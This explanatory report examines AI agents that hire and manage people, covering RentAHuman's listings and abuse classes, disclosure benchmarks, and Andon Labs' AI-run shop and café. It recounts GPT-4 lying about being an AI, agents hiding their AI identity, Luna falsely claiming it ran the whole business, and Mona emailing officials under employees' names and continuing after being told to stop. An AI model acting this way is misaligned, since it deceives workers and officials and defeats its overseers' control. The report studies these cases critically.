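In early 2026 an agent called Bengt hired a person for work that did need hands. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by giving them real businesses to run, had asked it to get a gym assembled. According to *Towards a happy future with AI employers*, the company's own account, Bengt found a worker online, gave instructions by phone, watched the work through a camera and paid about ten times the minimum wage. It didn't tell the worker that it was an AI or that it was watching. The worker had guessed it was an AI because the caller "sounded like a bot", and had no complaints.

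Progkids reports second-hand that Bengt had first tried TaskRabbit and kept looking after eight rejections. Bengt had not told those workers it was an AI either, so that was probably not why they refused.

Bengt did not volunteer that it was an AI, and neither did an AI shop manager that recruited staff in San Francisco. GPT-4, however, gave a false answer to a direct question. Of the three, only GPT-4 would have broken the minimum standard proposed in *Disclosure By Design* (2026), under which a model may play a role but should say plainly that it is an AI whenever somebody asks.

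Most models fall short of that standard. *RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from AISI, gave 17 text models roles such as customer service agent, with no instruction about disclosing their identity, and asked them direct questions written by real people. The rate at which models clearly admitted to being AI ranged from 8% to 92%. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate, followed by GPT-5.1 at 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 66%, while GPT-4o, a successor to the model that ARC tested, had a rate of 13%. Rates for six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The wording of the question affected the rate more than the choice of model did, and rates were lower in scenarios such as scams and dating, where an honest answer matters most, than in customer service.

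An operator can also make models less honest about being AI. When the researchers told the six best performers never to say that they were AI, their disclosure rate fell to between 3% and 27%. Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% without a role to below 5%. *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* describes an experiment in which models posed as human professionals. A general instruction to prioritise honesty barely increased disclosure, but specific permission to answer truthfully about their own nature increased it substantially.

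In *RealityTest* the person had come to the AI for service or company. An agent that is hiring needs something from the person and may lose it by being honest, so it could well be honest less often. *Trilemma* (2026) comes closer to that pressure by placing agents in a simulated office where honesty, confidentiality and finishing the job conflict. The TaskRabbit run, despite its faults, involved a real person, whereas some of the agents in *Trilemma* wrote that they were in a constructed simulation. An agent that believes its colleagues are invented may treat them differently from real ones.

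Better answers from AI agents about what they are would help only the people who ask. *RealityTest* put about 780 people in ambiguous conversations and invited them to find out what they were talking to, but they asked outright in only 31% of their replies. In other replies, they requested a video call, asked whether the other party was married, or tried to trick it into giving them a pancake recipe. The TaskRabbit worker did ask GPT-4 directly whether it was a robot, though as a joke.

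## RentAHuman: a market where agents can hire people

GPT-4 reached its TaskRabbit worker through an account meant for a human customer. RentAHuman, a website that launched in early February 2026, openly takes agents as customers. Software engineer Alexander Liteplo developed it with his cofounder Patricia Tani, and Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) likens it to a bare-bones Fiverr or Upwork. If agents already buy much physical work from people, those purchases should show up on RentAHuman.

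### From profile to payment

A worker sets up a profile with a location, a list of skills and an hourly rate. As Dallas Innovates' *‘RentAHuman’ Platform Includes North Texans Who Can Be Rented by AI Agents* explains, a customer can then message a worker directly or post a paid task, which the site calls a "bounty", and choose among the applicants. The bounty gives a description, a price, the number of workers wanted and the proof the customer will accept, often a photograph.

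A person can post a bounty by filling in a form on the website, and a program can send the same details through the site's API. An agent can also use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting AI models to outside services. A service that supports MCP gives the agent a list of functions, describing what each one does and which details it needs. RentAHuman's functions include searching for people, posting a bounty, reading applications and accepting one. The agent picks a function and fills in the details, so its owner does not have to write a program for the site.

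According to RentAHuman's setup guide, an agent can register itself with a name and an email address and immediately receive a working key. It can instead generate a short code that a person enters on the site to link the agent to their account. The software also gives each agent a pair of cryptographic keys, which prove that later requests come from whoever made the earlier ones. The keys do not show who that is, and an agent can create new identities at any time.

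Customers usually pay first, and the site holds the money in escrow until they approve the work. Ordinary accounts pay through a checkout page run by the payment company Stripe, where, according to the guide, an agent's human operator is expected to pay for booked services. Business accounts can pay afterwards. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* (2026), a profile of the site's technical interface, also lists wallet spending limits and payment in USDC, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. An agent with a funded wallet could therefore probably hire someone without a person at the checkout, although Parolari (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial llevaba años amenazando con quitarnos el trabajo*, notes that the documentation also provides for a person to approve payments.

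When the job is done, the worker sends the proof and the customer releases the money. In the guide's example, the worker on a job due on 1 April gets paid on 3 April if the customer does nothing. A customer can also open a dispute, which freezes the money until a site administrator decides.

The listed price is per worker. One of the guide's examples is a listing for ten people to hold signs in Times Square for two hours at $75 each, so the full cost is $750. At the same price, a listing with the maximum of 500 places would commit the customer to $37,500.

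### Many profiles, few finished jobs

On 3 December 2026, RentAHuman's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, though a profile shows only that somebody signed up.

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) contains the first careful count of jobs on the site. Mehta and Deshkumar, who are independent researchers, downloaded the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February, about two weeks after launch. The listings offered 12,049 places, and the site reported 539,000 registered workers, or about 45 for every place.

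Customers had filled fewer than 3% of those places, but the exact share is uncertain because some of the study's figures contradict each other. Mehta and Deshkumar count 295 filled places, which would be 2.4% of the total, but elsewhere they put the share at 0.8%. They also treat the 295 places as 295 listings when they report that 97.4% of all listings were at least partly filled.

They also give two totals for applications, 50,953 and 29,953. The lower one is probably right, because it equals the sum of their figures for the web page, the API and MCP. Even the lower total is about 100 applications per listing.

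Even a listing marked "completed" may not mean that anyone was paid. Of the 37 completed listings, 35 had no filled places. One of the researchers found a possible reason by applying for a small job, following an Instagram page and sending a screenshot as proof. The customer never accepted the application and never paid. Customers who ask for proof with the application can get the work before they owe anything. This was only one test, however, and some of the 35 customers may have given up on hiring.

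*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) repeated the exercise on 31 May and found 981 listings, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Customers had already cancelled 531. A cancelled listing is not necessarily a failed job, and neither study had payment data, so nobody outside the company knows how many jobs people have finished.

People have certainly finished some jobs on RentAHuman. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), an El País article, describes a person who was paid $70 to stand in central Budapest for two hours with a sign reading "An AI hired me for this job". The customer was actually a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 by walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it, a job listed without any explanation.

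Other jobs went badly. Soon after launch, a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco drew 30 applicants but was still not done two days later, according to Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human*. In February, WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days trying to earn money on the site. He offered to work for $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

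Rogers then applied for jobs himself. One customer offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it, but never replied. An agent called Adi offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic on behalf of an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. His last attempt was a job putting up flyers for 50 cents each. The meeting point changed while he was in a taxi, and when he arrived the flyers were not ready. He earned nothing, and The Decoder reports that every job was advertising for AI start-ups.

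In *Boss Moves*, an article for Futurism, Wilkins took this as confirmation that AI agents are not capable of managing people. Rogers's two days are poor evidence for that, since it is unclear which of his customers were agents, and Adi's fault was being too persistent. They are better evidence that ordinary demand was low. AI companies were buying publicity on a site that was itself in the news.

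Demand may have broadened since then. Y Combinator's *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the start-up investor that backs the company, mentions photographs of shops, recordings of household chores for training robots, and an AI-managed laundromat. In it, Liteplo claims the site reached $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks, though that figure is little guide to how much workers earned. By December the home page advertised street signs, product testing and design comparisons, all of which ordinary companies might want. But in October Parolari still reported that some users had received hardly any offers or had trouble getting paid.

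### Who is behind a listing

Mehta and Deshkumar could tell how each listing reached the site because the server gives every account an identifier that depends on how it logs in. People and agents posted 204 listings through the web page, 52 through the API and 47 through MCP. The paper calls the API and MCP the programmatic channels, and together they account for 99 listings, or 32.7% of the total. Only 28 accounts posted those 99 listings, and the five busiest posted 49 of them.

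Listings that arrive through the API don't necessarily come from agents. A person can write ten listings in a spreadsheet and send them with a short script. MCP usually involves an AI model, but the model may only be passing on what its owner dictated. The owner can also control what the model does. For example, the company Sazabi lets customers switch its agent's hiring and payment tools on or off, according to *RentAHuman*, its guide to connecting the agent to the site.

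An agent that operates a web browser can also be mistaken for a human visitor, so Mehta and Deshkumar treat 32.7% as a lower bound on automated posting. The figure is neither a lower nor an upper bound on how often agents hire on their own initiative.

Some listings also showed direct signs of automation. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another customer's listings told workers to send their results to an address that always refers to the computer using it, so no worker could have used it. A person would be unlikely to write this by hand, so it is good evidence that software produced the listings, but somebody may still have decided what the software should ask for.

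The same doubt applies to the most striking examples. An account called Bubo Dangerson offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and 31 people applied. Mehta and Deshkumar find the technical detail consistent with an agent writing alone, but a person could also have written the post as a joke. A more mundane case may matter more. An account called Cursor Agent, apparently working from inside a programming tool, posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that coding assistants could pass work to paid strangers without the developer noticing, though they have no evidence that this developer failed to notice.

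The site's labels can't establish whether a human or an agent posted a listing, because customers choose them or the platform assigns them, and the public data offers no way to check them. In February, 300 of the 303 listings were labelled "human", including all 99 from the programmatic channels. The labels had become more varied by the end of May. Of the 779 listings that YeckehZaare analysed in detail, 676 were labelled as human, 72 as agent or bot, and 31 as "other". The 72 agent or bot listings came from only 20 displayed names.

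The two studies' figures of 32.7% and 9% don't show that agents' share of the market fell, because the first is based on channels and the second on labels. Liteplo may have given the best account when he told Pérez Colomé that humans who run or use agents post most of the listings, and that the site knows this because its users identify themselves. This is still self-description, but the founder of a site that markets itself as a place for agents to hire people has little reason to play down agents' role.

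To establish that an agent acted alone, an investigator would need a record of its run showing what its owner had asked for, whether anyone approved the listing and who authorised the payment. The agent's operator or the company that serves the model may have such a record, but a labour market normally does not.

### What customers ask for

YeckehZaare arrived at the 779 listings by removing advertisements, offers of services and posts that contained no task. Two people then coded each listing separately, and a third settled disagreements. The work required physical action in 378 listings (48.5%). Photographs served as proof in 37.1%, and 24.4% involved the worker's own account on another service. In 30.9%, the worker had to supply something that identified them.

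Mehta and Deshkumar found far less on-site work in February, but their figures are unreliable here as well. They report 14 on-site listings, or 8.3% of the total, but 14 out of 303 is 4.6%, and 8.3% would be 25 listings. They also seem to have relied on each listing's location settings, whereas YeckehZaare's coders read the whole text, so the later figure is more reliable.

So about half of the demand is for work that requires a body. Agents can already do much of the rest, such as writing and software testing, but some remote jobs depend on the worker being a person. An agent could press the "follow" button on Instagram, but customers pay humans to do it because humans have genuine accounts. As with CAPTCHAs, better models will not remove this need while websites keep trying to exclude programs. The need for human bodies may shrink sooner, partly through the efforts of workers who film their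 household chores for robotics companies.

Listings with an agent label asked for physical action more often than those with a human label (75.0% against 44.7%). This would be expected if agents hire people mainly for what they cannot do themselves. However, 30 of the 72 agent listings were for research fieldwork, and a few busy accounts could have produced much of the difference. YeckehZaare, who chose the main comparison after seeing the data, treats the result as a hypothesis to test on new listings.

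Identity checks apply mostly to workers, who may have to prove who they are to a customer that registered with a name and an email address.

### Abuse, and how easily a filter finds it

Two coders read all of Mehta and Deshkumar's 303 listings independently, marked those that raised a security concern, and sorted these into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median price per worker |
|---|---|---|
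| Opening accounts for someone else | 8 | $13 |
| Posing as another person at work | 4 | $60 an hour |
| Reconnaissance and checking facts on the spot | 12 | $10 |
| Paid social media activity | 5 | $1 |
| Help with getting past login codes | 1 | $60 |
| Abuse of referral and promotional offers | 5 | $4 |

The median offer across all listings is $25 per worker, excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Mehta and Deshkumar summarise this figure as the price of abuse, but it isn't limited to abusive listings.

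The classes add up to 35 listings, but the later test of screening rules counts 51 cases of abuse, and the paper does not explain the other 16. The share of abusive listings is therefore between 12% and 17%. Earlier research cited in the paper found abuse in about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance website, so RentAHuman's share is not unusually high. The paper's stronger argument is that RentAHuman makes recruiting convenient. A program can recruit there without visiting a criminal forum or winning anyone's trust, and escrow gives workers some reason to believe they will be paid.

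The agreement they report between the coders also looks too high. For the first step, they give a Cohen's κ of 0.86, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The coders disagreed on 24 listings, so they agreed on 92.1%. If each marked about 51 listings as a concern, they would agree on about 72% by chance, which gives κ = (0.921 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.72. That is still respectable, but the coders could agree about a customer's purpose and both be wrong.

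The reconnaissance class shows how this could happen. Seven of its twelve listings asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Another listing that the coders marked as a concern asked someone to meet a man outside a venue in Barcelona with a cold soft drink. The library calls could be meant to check an online map, and the drink request could be a joke between friends. Either could also be a test of whether a stranger will follow instructions. A moderator reading the same text would be no better able than the coders to tell which it was.

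Mehta and Deshkumar then tested seven simple screening rules. Five look for wording about opening accounts, shared login details, login codes, secrecy or impersonation, and paid follows. One flags attempts to move contact or payment off the site, and another flags listings with many openings at a low price. Together the rules flagged 52 listings. The researchers considered 51 of them abusive and one harmless.

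A real filter would probably do worse. The researchers wrote the rules after labelling the listings, then tested them on the same listings. They argue that this order avoids circularity, but it also let them fit the rules to examples they had already seen. A fair test would use new listings. Customers could also adapt, for instance by splitting one listing with many places into several smaller ones. That would defeat the rule on cheap mass jobs, which alone flagged 35 of the 52.

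Keyword rules can fail badly on unfamiliar wording. In YeckehZaare's study, an automatic extractor built from such rules identified only 25 of the 241 listings that asked for proof of identity. Finding abuse is a different task, but keyword rules for it also depend on guessing in advance how people will phrase things.

RentAHuman could have screened its listings manually in February, without a sophisticated filter. After launch week, customers posted only about 10 to 15 a day, so one employee could have read them all. Yet listings that openly sought large numbers of accounts stayed up for their full term. Manual review would become expensive if the market grew to the size implied by its profile count.

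### The market as a chokepoint

RentAHuman can see far more than any worker it supplies. It holds the listings and the messages that customers and workers exchange on the site, and it can reject a job or close an account. It already turns some people away automatically. In JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a lawyer in Iran describes registering as a worker and learning that bounties were not available there. The site can likewise refuse customers because of their listings.

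Workers see much less. A job posted by a program may be labeled "human", and the name beside the label can change; one MCP account used three. The description covers the immediate task but rarely the reason for it. Workers can decline, but the median listing in February had 29 applications, so the customer can usually choose someone else.

Workers are even less likely to refuse a job when it is divided among them, as with the parcel passed between several workers. The JURIST commentary gives the example of surveillance split into small observations by different strangers. The platform might notice the pattern, since all the pieces could pass through its servers, but it would have to compare listings rather than filter them one at a time.

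The customer could also spread the pieces over several accounts. Agents can create new identities freely, so payment is probably the best way to link the accounts. Accounts that pay with the same card are easy to connect, but those that use separate cryptocurrency wallets take more work. RentAHuman could ask for proof of identity before an account spends more than a small amount, much as its customers ask workers for theirs.

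Mehta and Deshkumar recommend showing applicants whether a listing came through the web page, the API or MCP. This would take little work because the server already has the information. It would not reveal whether an agent acted alone or what the job was for, but it would be more reliable than a label the customer chooses. They also propose requiring agents to get a person's explicit approval before using such a market for high-risk categories of work. This would help when an agent oversteps its instructions, but not when its owner wants the abuse.

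RentAHuman's main weakness as a chokepoint is that an agent can hire elsewhere. Its direct rivals are still small. YeckehZaare found one listing on Human Pages in May and none in August, while GoHireHumans went from none to four. Another service, RentHuman, offers workers in Russia and adds a 20% fee to their pay. But general labour sites have far more experience matching customers with workers, and an agent can use them through a borrowed or ordinary-looking account, as GPT-4 did. Strict screening at RentAHuman would stop careless customers, but determined ones would go to other sites.

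No regulator appears to have announced action against RentAHuman by early December 2026, although one could be investigating privately. The company's guide for agents sets out account limits and a dispute procedure, but it does not describe any review of a listing's purpose before publication. RentAHuman may well screen listings without publicly explaining how.

Existing law also leaves it unclear who the employer is. Since it cannot be the agent, the JURIST commentary names the agent's developer, the account owner and the platform as candidates. It is also unclear whether the worker counts as an employee. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were entitled to the minimum wage, largely because the company controlled their work so tightly. An agent that dictates every step and demands photographs of each could strengthen a similar claim, while a single ten-minute job that the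 worker chose freely would weaken it. Criminal liability is just as unsettled when a worker unknowingly helps with a crime. In practice, an unpaid worker or an investigator would have to start with whoever funded the escrow, and RentAHuman is best placed to know who that was.

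## An AI manager with human staff: the San Francisco shop and the Stockholm café

In April 2026 Andon Labs, whose agent Bengt had hired someone to assemble a gym, put one agent in charge of a shop in San Francisco and another in charge of a café in Stockholm. Most jobs on RentAHuman take a few minutes or hours, but an agent that runs a shop or café has to keep the same people paid, supplied and coming to work for months.

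The company's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, had worked with Anthropic on Project Vend, in which AI models ran vending machines. Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* reports that Wall Street Journal reporters talked one of these agents into giving away its entire stock. Petersson told NBC News that the vending agents mostly failed to grasp that they were nearly bankrupt and kept buying. Anthropic concluded that its agents still needed substantial human support even with new tools and better business logic, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*.

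### Luna opens a shop

Andon Market opened on 10 April in Cow Hollow, an upscale district of San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, internet access and up to $100,000 to create and stock the shop. It told Luna to make a profit. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Anthropic's best at the time, and a fast but easily confused Google model supplied its voice. Customers pick up a corded phone and tell Luna what they are buying, and Luna sets up the payment on an iPad.

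Luna chose the stock, which included books, candles, board games and art prints, and haggled with suppliers over it. It also ordered the internet connection, waste collection and alarm system. It found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them after the job and left a review. Another contractor built the furniture and shelves. Luna had first tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, probably because it could not work the country menu on TaskRabbit, according to NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?*

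Within five minutes of starting, Luna set up profiles on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist. It wrote a job description and uploaded the articles of incorporation to verify the business. By Luna's count, more than 100 people applied. It rejected students who wanted part-time work, because they had no retail experience. It interviewed about 20 people by video call with its camera off. RetailWire reports that the interviews lasted five to fifteen minutes, that Luna did most of the talking, and that about half the applicants received offers. If that means half of those interviewed, Luna made about ten offers for two jobs, so several people probably declined.

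Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When an Andon Labs employee asked why, it replied that mentioning it in a job listing would confuse candidates and put off good ones. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna answered that it was an AI and had no face. It thus met the minimum standard of admitting to being an AI when asked, which GPT-4 had failed to meet on TaskRabbit. The painter who did the shop's mural learned that Luna was an AI only by confronting it, and told NBC News that the experience "felt a bit like a scam".

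The painter finished the job anyway. Felix Johnson, one of the two people hired, also went ahead, though he had been wary because he associated the job site with AI scams. Both could see what the work was and were free to refuse it, but painting a wall and minding a shop are harmless, and the pay was real. We can therefore infer little from their acceptance about how people would respond to a request that looked dangerous.

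### What people had to do

Andon Labs employees set up Luna's software, opened its bank and email accounts and signed the lease. Petersson said that Luna sometimes struggled with permits and other legal matters, so the company helped with those too. He also told NBC News that Luna had "full financial autonomy" below the cap of about $100,000, but the company still approves significant purchases.

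NBC News reports that Andon Labs had listed hiring an employee among Luna's priorities before the shop opened. The company's launch post, as quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, instead says Luna hired because it recognized that it needed staff. Luna chose whom to hire, but Andon Labs had already decided that it should hire someone, as ARC had done with GPT-4.

Johnson does the work Luna cannot, such as watering plants, cleaning, handling stock, putting out the sign and greeting customers. He has also contributed some ideas. Bloomberg News' *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* describes a scheme he helped start, with Luna's approval, to display paintings by local artists.

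Luna's account of who does what is unreliable. In an email to NBC News, it claimed to handle the full business, including signing the lease. Leah Stamm, the employee who had worked most closely with it, called this a lie. It was more likely a careless fabrication, since Luna gained nothing by it and also told the reporter by phone that the shop sold tea, only to retract that within minutes. Luna's post on Andon Market's website, *On Running a Real Business*, is more plausible because it admits to limits. Luna wrote that it made dozens of decisions a day without approval, including orders for tinned seafood and changes to staff schedules, and turned to "the Board" when a tool broke. A log of its actions would be much better evidence than either statement.

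Luna also made scheduling mistakes. It arranged for an internet router to arrive at 8 a.m. on a Sunday, and only then asked Stamm whether she could be there to set it up. It also failed to schedule any staff for a day when the shop was due to open. RetailWire, citing Business Insider, says this was the opening day, while Moneywise says it was the second.

### The dismissal

In August, news outlets reported that Luna had fired a human worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Under the handbook Luna had written, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. But as The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) explains, Luna had lost track of the handbook and kept forgiving the employee for weeks.

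Andon Labs then told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and asked it a leading question about whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna first suggested a formal warning and recommended dismissal only after further guidance, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store*. Bernama's *AI Store Manager Recommends Firing 1st Human Employee In San Francisco* (2026) adds that people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

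People raised the problem, hinted at the answer, asked again when Luna gave a milder one, and dismissed the worker themselves. Petersson acknowledged that this was a single event and that the company had to remind Luna to act. He also said the company had not been sure that current models would recommend a dismissal at all. The episode shows that one would, but it is poor evidence that Luna would have dismissed anyone on its own. Luna had been lenient for weeks, perhaps only because it forgot.

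Luna had been stricter when it could see the evidence. It can examine still images from a security camera, and in the spring it noticed an employee using a phone during a quiet hour and tightened the rules on phones. Petersson said this felt dystopian. A manager that monitors staff closely but has a poor memory may treat them inconsistently, because what it punishes depends on what it has recently seen.

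### Mona and the Swedish authorities

The café opened in Stockholm in mid-April, a few days after the shop. Andon Labs signed the lease and handed it to Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, with a budget of about $21,000. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, describes Mona's instructions as simple: run a profitable café, be friendly and easygoing, and work out the details. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* summarises the company's account of the first two weeks. Mona read the lease and listed its tasks, with registering the food business, getting the landlord's approvals and a $13,000 deposit at the top. It advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed, rejected candidates with too little speciality coffee experience, and hired two baristas, whom it manages through Slack.

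Mona also arranged electricity, internet and accounts with wholesalers. According to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, it obtained permits for food and outdoor seating. Getting a permit is a harder test than ordering stock, because a public authority has to approve it and payment alone is not enough.

Swedes usually identify themselves to banks and public authorities with BankID, an electronic identity that banks issue to individuals with a Swedish personal identity number. Companies do not have a BankID, so someone authorised to act for the company logs in with their own. An AI agent cannot get one either, so a person has to log in or sign when a service requires BankID. Mona could apply for outdoor seating by itself because the police website for those permits did not require BankID.

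Andon Labs recounts that Mona submitted a sketch of the pavement seating that it had generated without ever having seen the street. The police returned it for revision, and Mona got the permit after revising the application. By checking the application's content, the police found a problem that an identity check would have missed, but they had to spend time on an invented drawing.

Mona emailed the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. The company told it to stop, but it did the same under a different colleague's name. This licence is unusually personal under Swedish law, since the municipality examines whether the people behind the business are suitable and tests their knowledge of alcohol law. An employee's name on an email doesn't show that they meet these requirements. The impersonation was more troubling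 than Luna's claim about the lease because it had a stated purpose and continued after a direct instruction to stop.

Requiring a named person therefore does very little to hinder an AI agent unless the authority verifies the name. BankID is a strong check because the person must actively approve the login, but it can still fail if they approve every request the agent makes.

### Mistakes that staff could see

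In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas explained that they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes because fresh ones kept spoiling, although the tomatoes were for sandwiches. The staff displayed Mona's odder purchases to customers on a shelf called the "Hall of Shame".

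The lack of a body explains only some of these mistakes. The ones with the eggs and the sketch of the street came from not seeing the place. A photograph of the kitchen or a list of its equipment would probably have prevented the egg mistake. The orders for 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves have more to do with memory. Hanna Petersson, who works on the technical side at Andon Labs, told the Associated Press that once an old order falls outside Mona's context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), Mona forgets having made it. Luna's lost handbook seems to have the same cause.

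Other mistakes took up people's time. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders elsewhere. One arrived at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with another supplier within 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. InternetUA's *Закупив помідори і яйця. Як ШІ керує шведською кав’ярнею* (2026) adds that Mona warned a barista about a nonexistent event for 150 people.

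Agents will probably need less of this help in future. Cameras are cheap, current models read images well, and requiring Mona to check a stock list before each order would prevent most duplicates. Both agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have since come out. But somebody still has to install the camera, point it at the right shelf and notice when something blocks its view.

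For now, the staff are a useful check on errors they can see. McMillanDoolittle's *Anthropic AI Merchant and Andon Labs AI Store Manager*, a retail consultancy's summary of press coverage, credits the hourly staff rather than the AI with averting major mistakes at the San Francisco shop. Baristas find out about an unwanted order because they have to carry it inside, but they would not know about an email to the licensing office unless somebody showed it to them. People who could read Mona's messages had to catch that error.

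Staff also correct a manager more freely when it cannot hurt them. Andon Labs is the formal employer at both businesses, and at the shop it guarantees the workers' pay and legal protections. In its launch post, the company promised that nobody's livelihood would depend on an AI's judgment alone, but added "For now". According to blooloop, it expects such guarantees to become "intractable" later. A barista whose hours depended entirely on Mona might hesitate to put its purchases on display.

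Andon Labs calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage" in *Andon Labs*, its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. But people at its own shops caught the problem with the eggs, the impersonation and the forgotten handbook, which suggests that human supervision can work. However, the company had about ten employees watching two small businesses, in addition to the people who worked in them. A firm that used agents to run a thousand cafés would do so largely to avoid paying for that much supervision.

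### Publicity, research and losses

In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) sees no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. The mural painter similarly objected to doing publicity for the company and its investors. The shop's website advertises coverage on the front page of The New York Times, and the first customer got a sweatshirt worth about $70 after mentioning that he might make a video.

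Andon Labs replies that it wants people to see what AI can do before such businesses become common. Petersson told NBC News that the company was not claiming the result would be good for the world, and that others should decide what to do with the information. The company also describes the café as a controlled environment for finding out how agents fail, rather than a commercial venture. It has reported embarrassing errors, which makes its account more credible, although stories like the one about exploding eggs also bring it publicity.

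Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects that the suppliers and officials, unlike Andon Labs' employees, did not agree to take part. This objection does not depend on the company's motives. When Mona makes a mistake with an order, it often sends the supplier several emails headed "EMERGENCY". A wholesaler can drop a bad customer or charge it more, but the police have to process every application. If many agents applied for permits this way, authorities would have good reason to demand BankID, which would make the process harder for people who do not have it.

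Both have done badly as businesses. The café took 44,000 kronor, about $4,660, in its first two weeks. Mona had charged one customer $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a start-up $317 to name a pastry after it for three months. If the total includes those payments, they make up 27% of it. By early May sales had passed $5,700, but less than $5,000 of the original budget remained. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs, so the low balance was not yet proof of failure.

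The later figures are harder to excuse. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café made in sales, or more. Even at $10 each, ten purchases bring in $100, compared with an average of about $330 a day in the first two weeks. A daily income of $100 would probably not pay one barista for the six hours the café is open, let alone the rent.

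Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) relays a September SFGate report of a shop with no customers that was losing money fast. One visit is weak evidence of a month's trade, but Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses. Schäfer describes the staff as content, whereas Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that other workers found having an AI manager "nauseating and disgusting". Many human-run boutiques and cafés also lose money in their first year, and without a comparable shop run by a person, nobody can tell how much of the loss Luna caused. But neither business comes close to showing that an agent could pay for its own premises, staff and computing.

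### Why somebody has to sign

Andon Market's website calls the shop "AI-owned" and gives Luna's title as "Owner", but Luna legally owns nothing. Only legal persons, such as humans and companies, can hold property, owe debts, sue or be sued, and AI agents are not legal persons. Luna can still make contracts, because US law allows software to conclude them without anyone reviewing them. Those contracts bind whoever is using the software, in this case Andon Labs.

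Stamm explained the lease by saying that some of these things legally require a handwritten signature and a notary. Some reports took this to mean that the lease itself required both, but commercial leases in California do not generally need a notary. A landlord needs a tenant who owes the rent and whom a court can order to pay it. A better signature, or a robot hand to write it with, would not make Luna such a tenant.

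The same reasoning applies to the other documents, though each gives an overseer something different.

| Dependency | Why the law wants a person or company | What an overseer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Lease | Somebody must owe the rent and answer for damage | A landlord who can refuse the tenant or enforce the terms |
| Bank account | Banks must know whose money they hold | A bank that can question payments or freeze the account |
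| Food registration | Somebody must answer for unsafe food | Inspectors who can enter the premises and close them |
| Employment | Somebody must pay wages and taxes and keep the workplace safe | An employer that workers and regulators can take to court |

An academic at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, quoted by InternetUA, asks who would be to blame if a customer at the café got food poisoning. European food law fairly clearly places the duty on the food business operator, defined as the natural or legal person responsible for meeting the rules. Mona cannot be that person, so the company behind the café would be responsible for what Mona ordered and how the baristas stored it. It is less clear whether the company would have noticed the danger in time.

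This dependency will not shrink as models improve. Even an agent that could see every shelf and never forgot an order would need a legal person to rent the room, unless the law changed. A business that stays at one address also can't easily avoid this requirement, since inspectors and creditors know where to find it.

But this requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because an agent needs only one willing person or company to sign for it, and there are many to choose from. When Luna uploaded the articles of incorporation, the job sites could learn that a company existed, but not who was using the account. A landlord usually looks at a tenant's finances and planned use of the space, and has little reason to ask who will choose the stock. The person or company also signs at the start, before the agent has done anything worth objecting to. Andon Labs signed once for the San Francisco shop,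 and if the rent arrives on time, the landlord may have no reason to ask who is running it until the lease ends in about 2029.

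## Distant principals who hired strangers: laptop farms and sabotage recruited online

Anyone who worked for Luna or Mona could find out that Andon Labs was behind the agent. Other people have been hired by distant principals who used false names, and some of those workers are now in prison. Their cases are probably the best evidence on how well a society can control a principal beyond its reach by policing the people that principal hires.

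### The Americans who hosted laptops

North Korea raises money by placing thousands of programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, lists North Korea, China, Russia, South-East Asia and Africa among the places where they live. They can write code from any of these places, but they need local help to receive a company laptop at an American address, keep it connected from an American home and pass for American staff.

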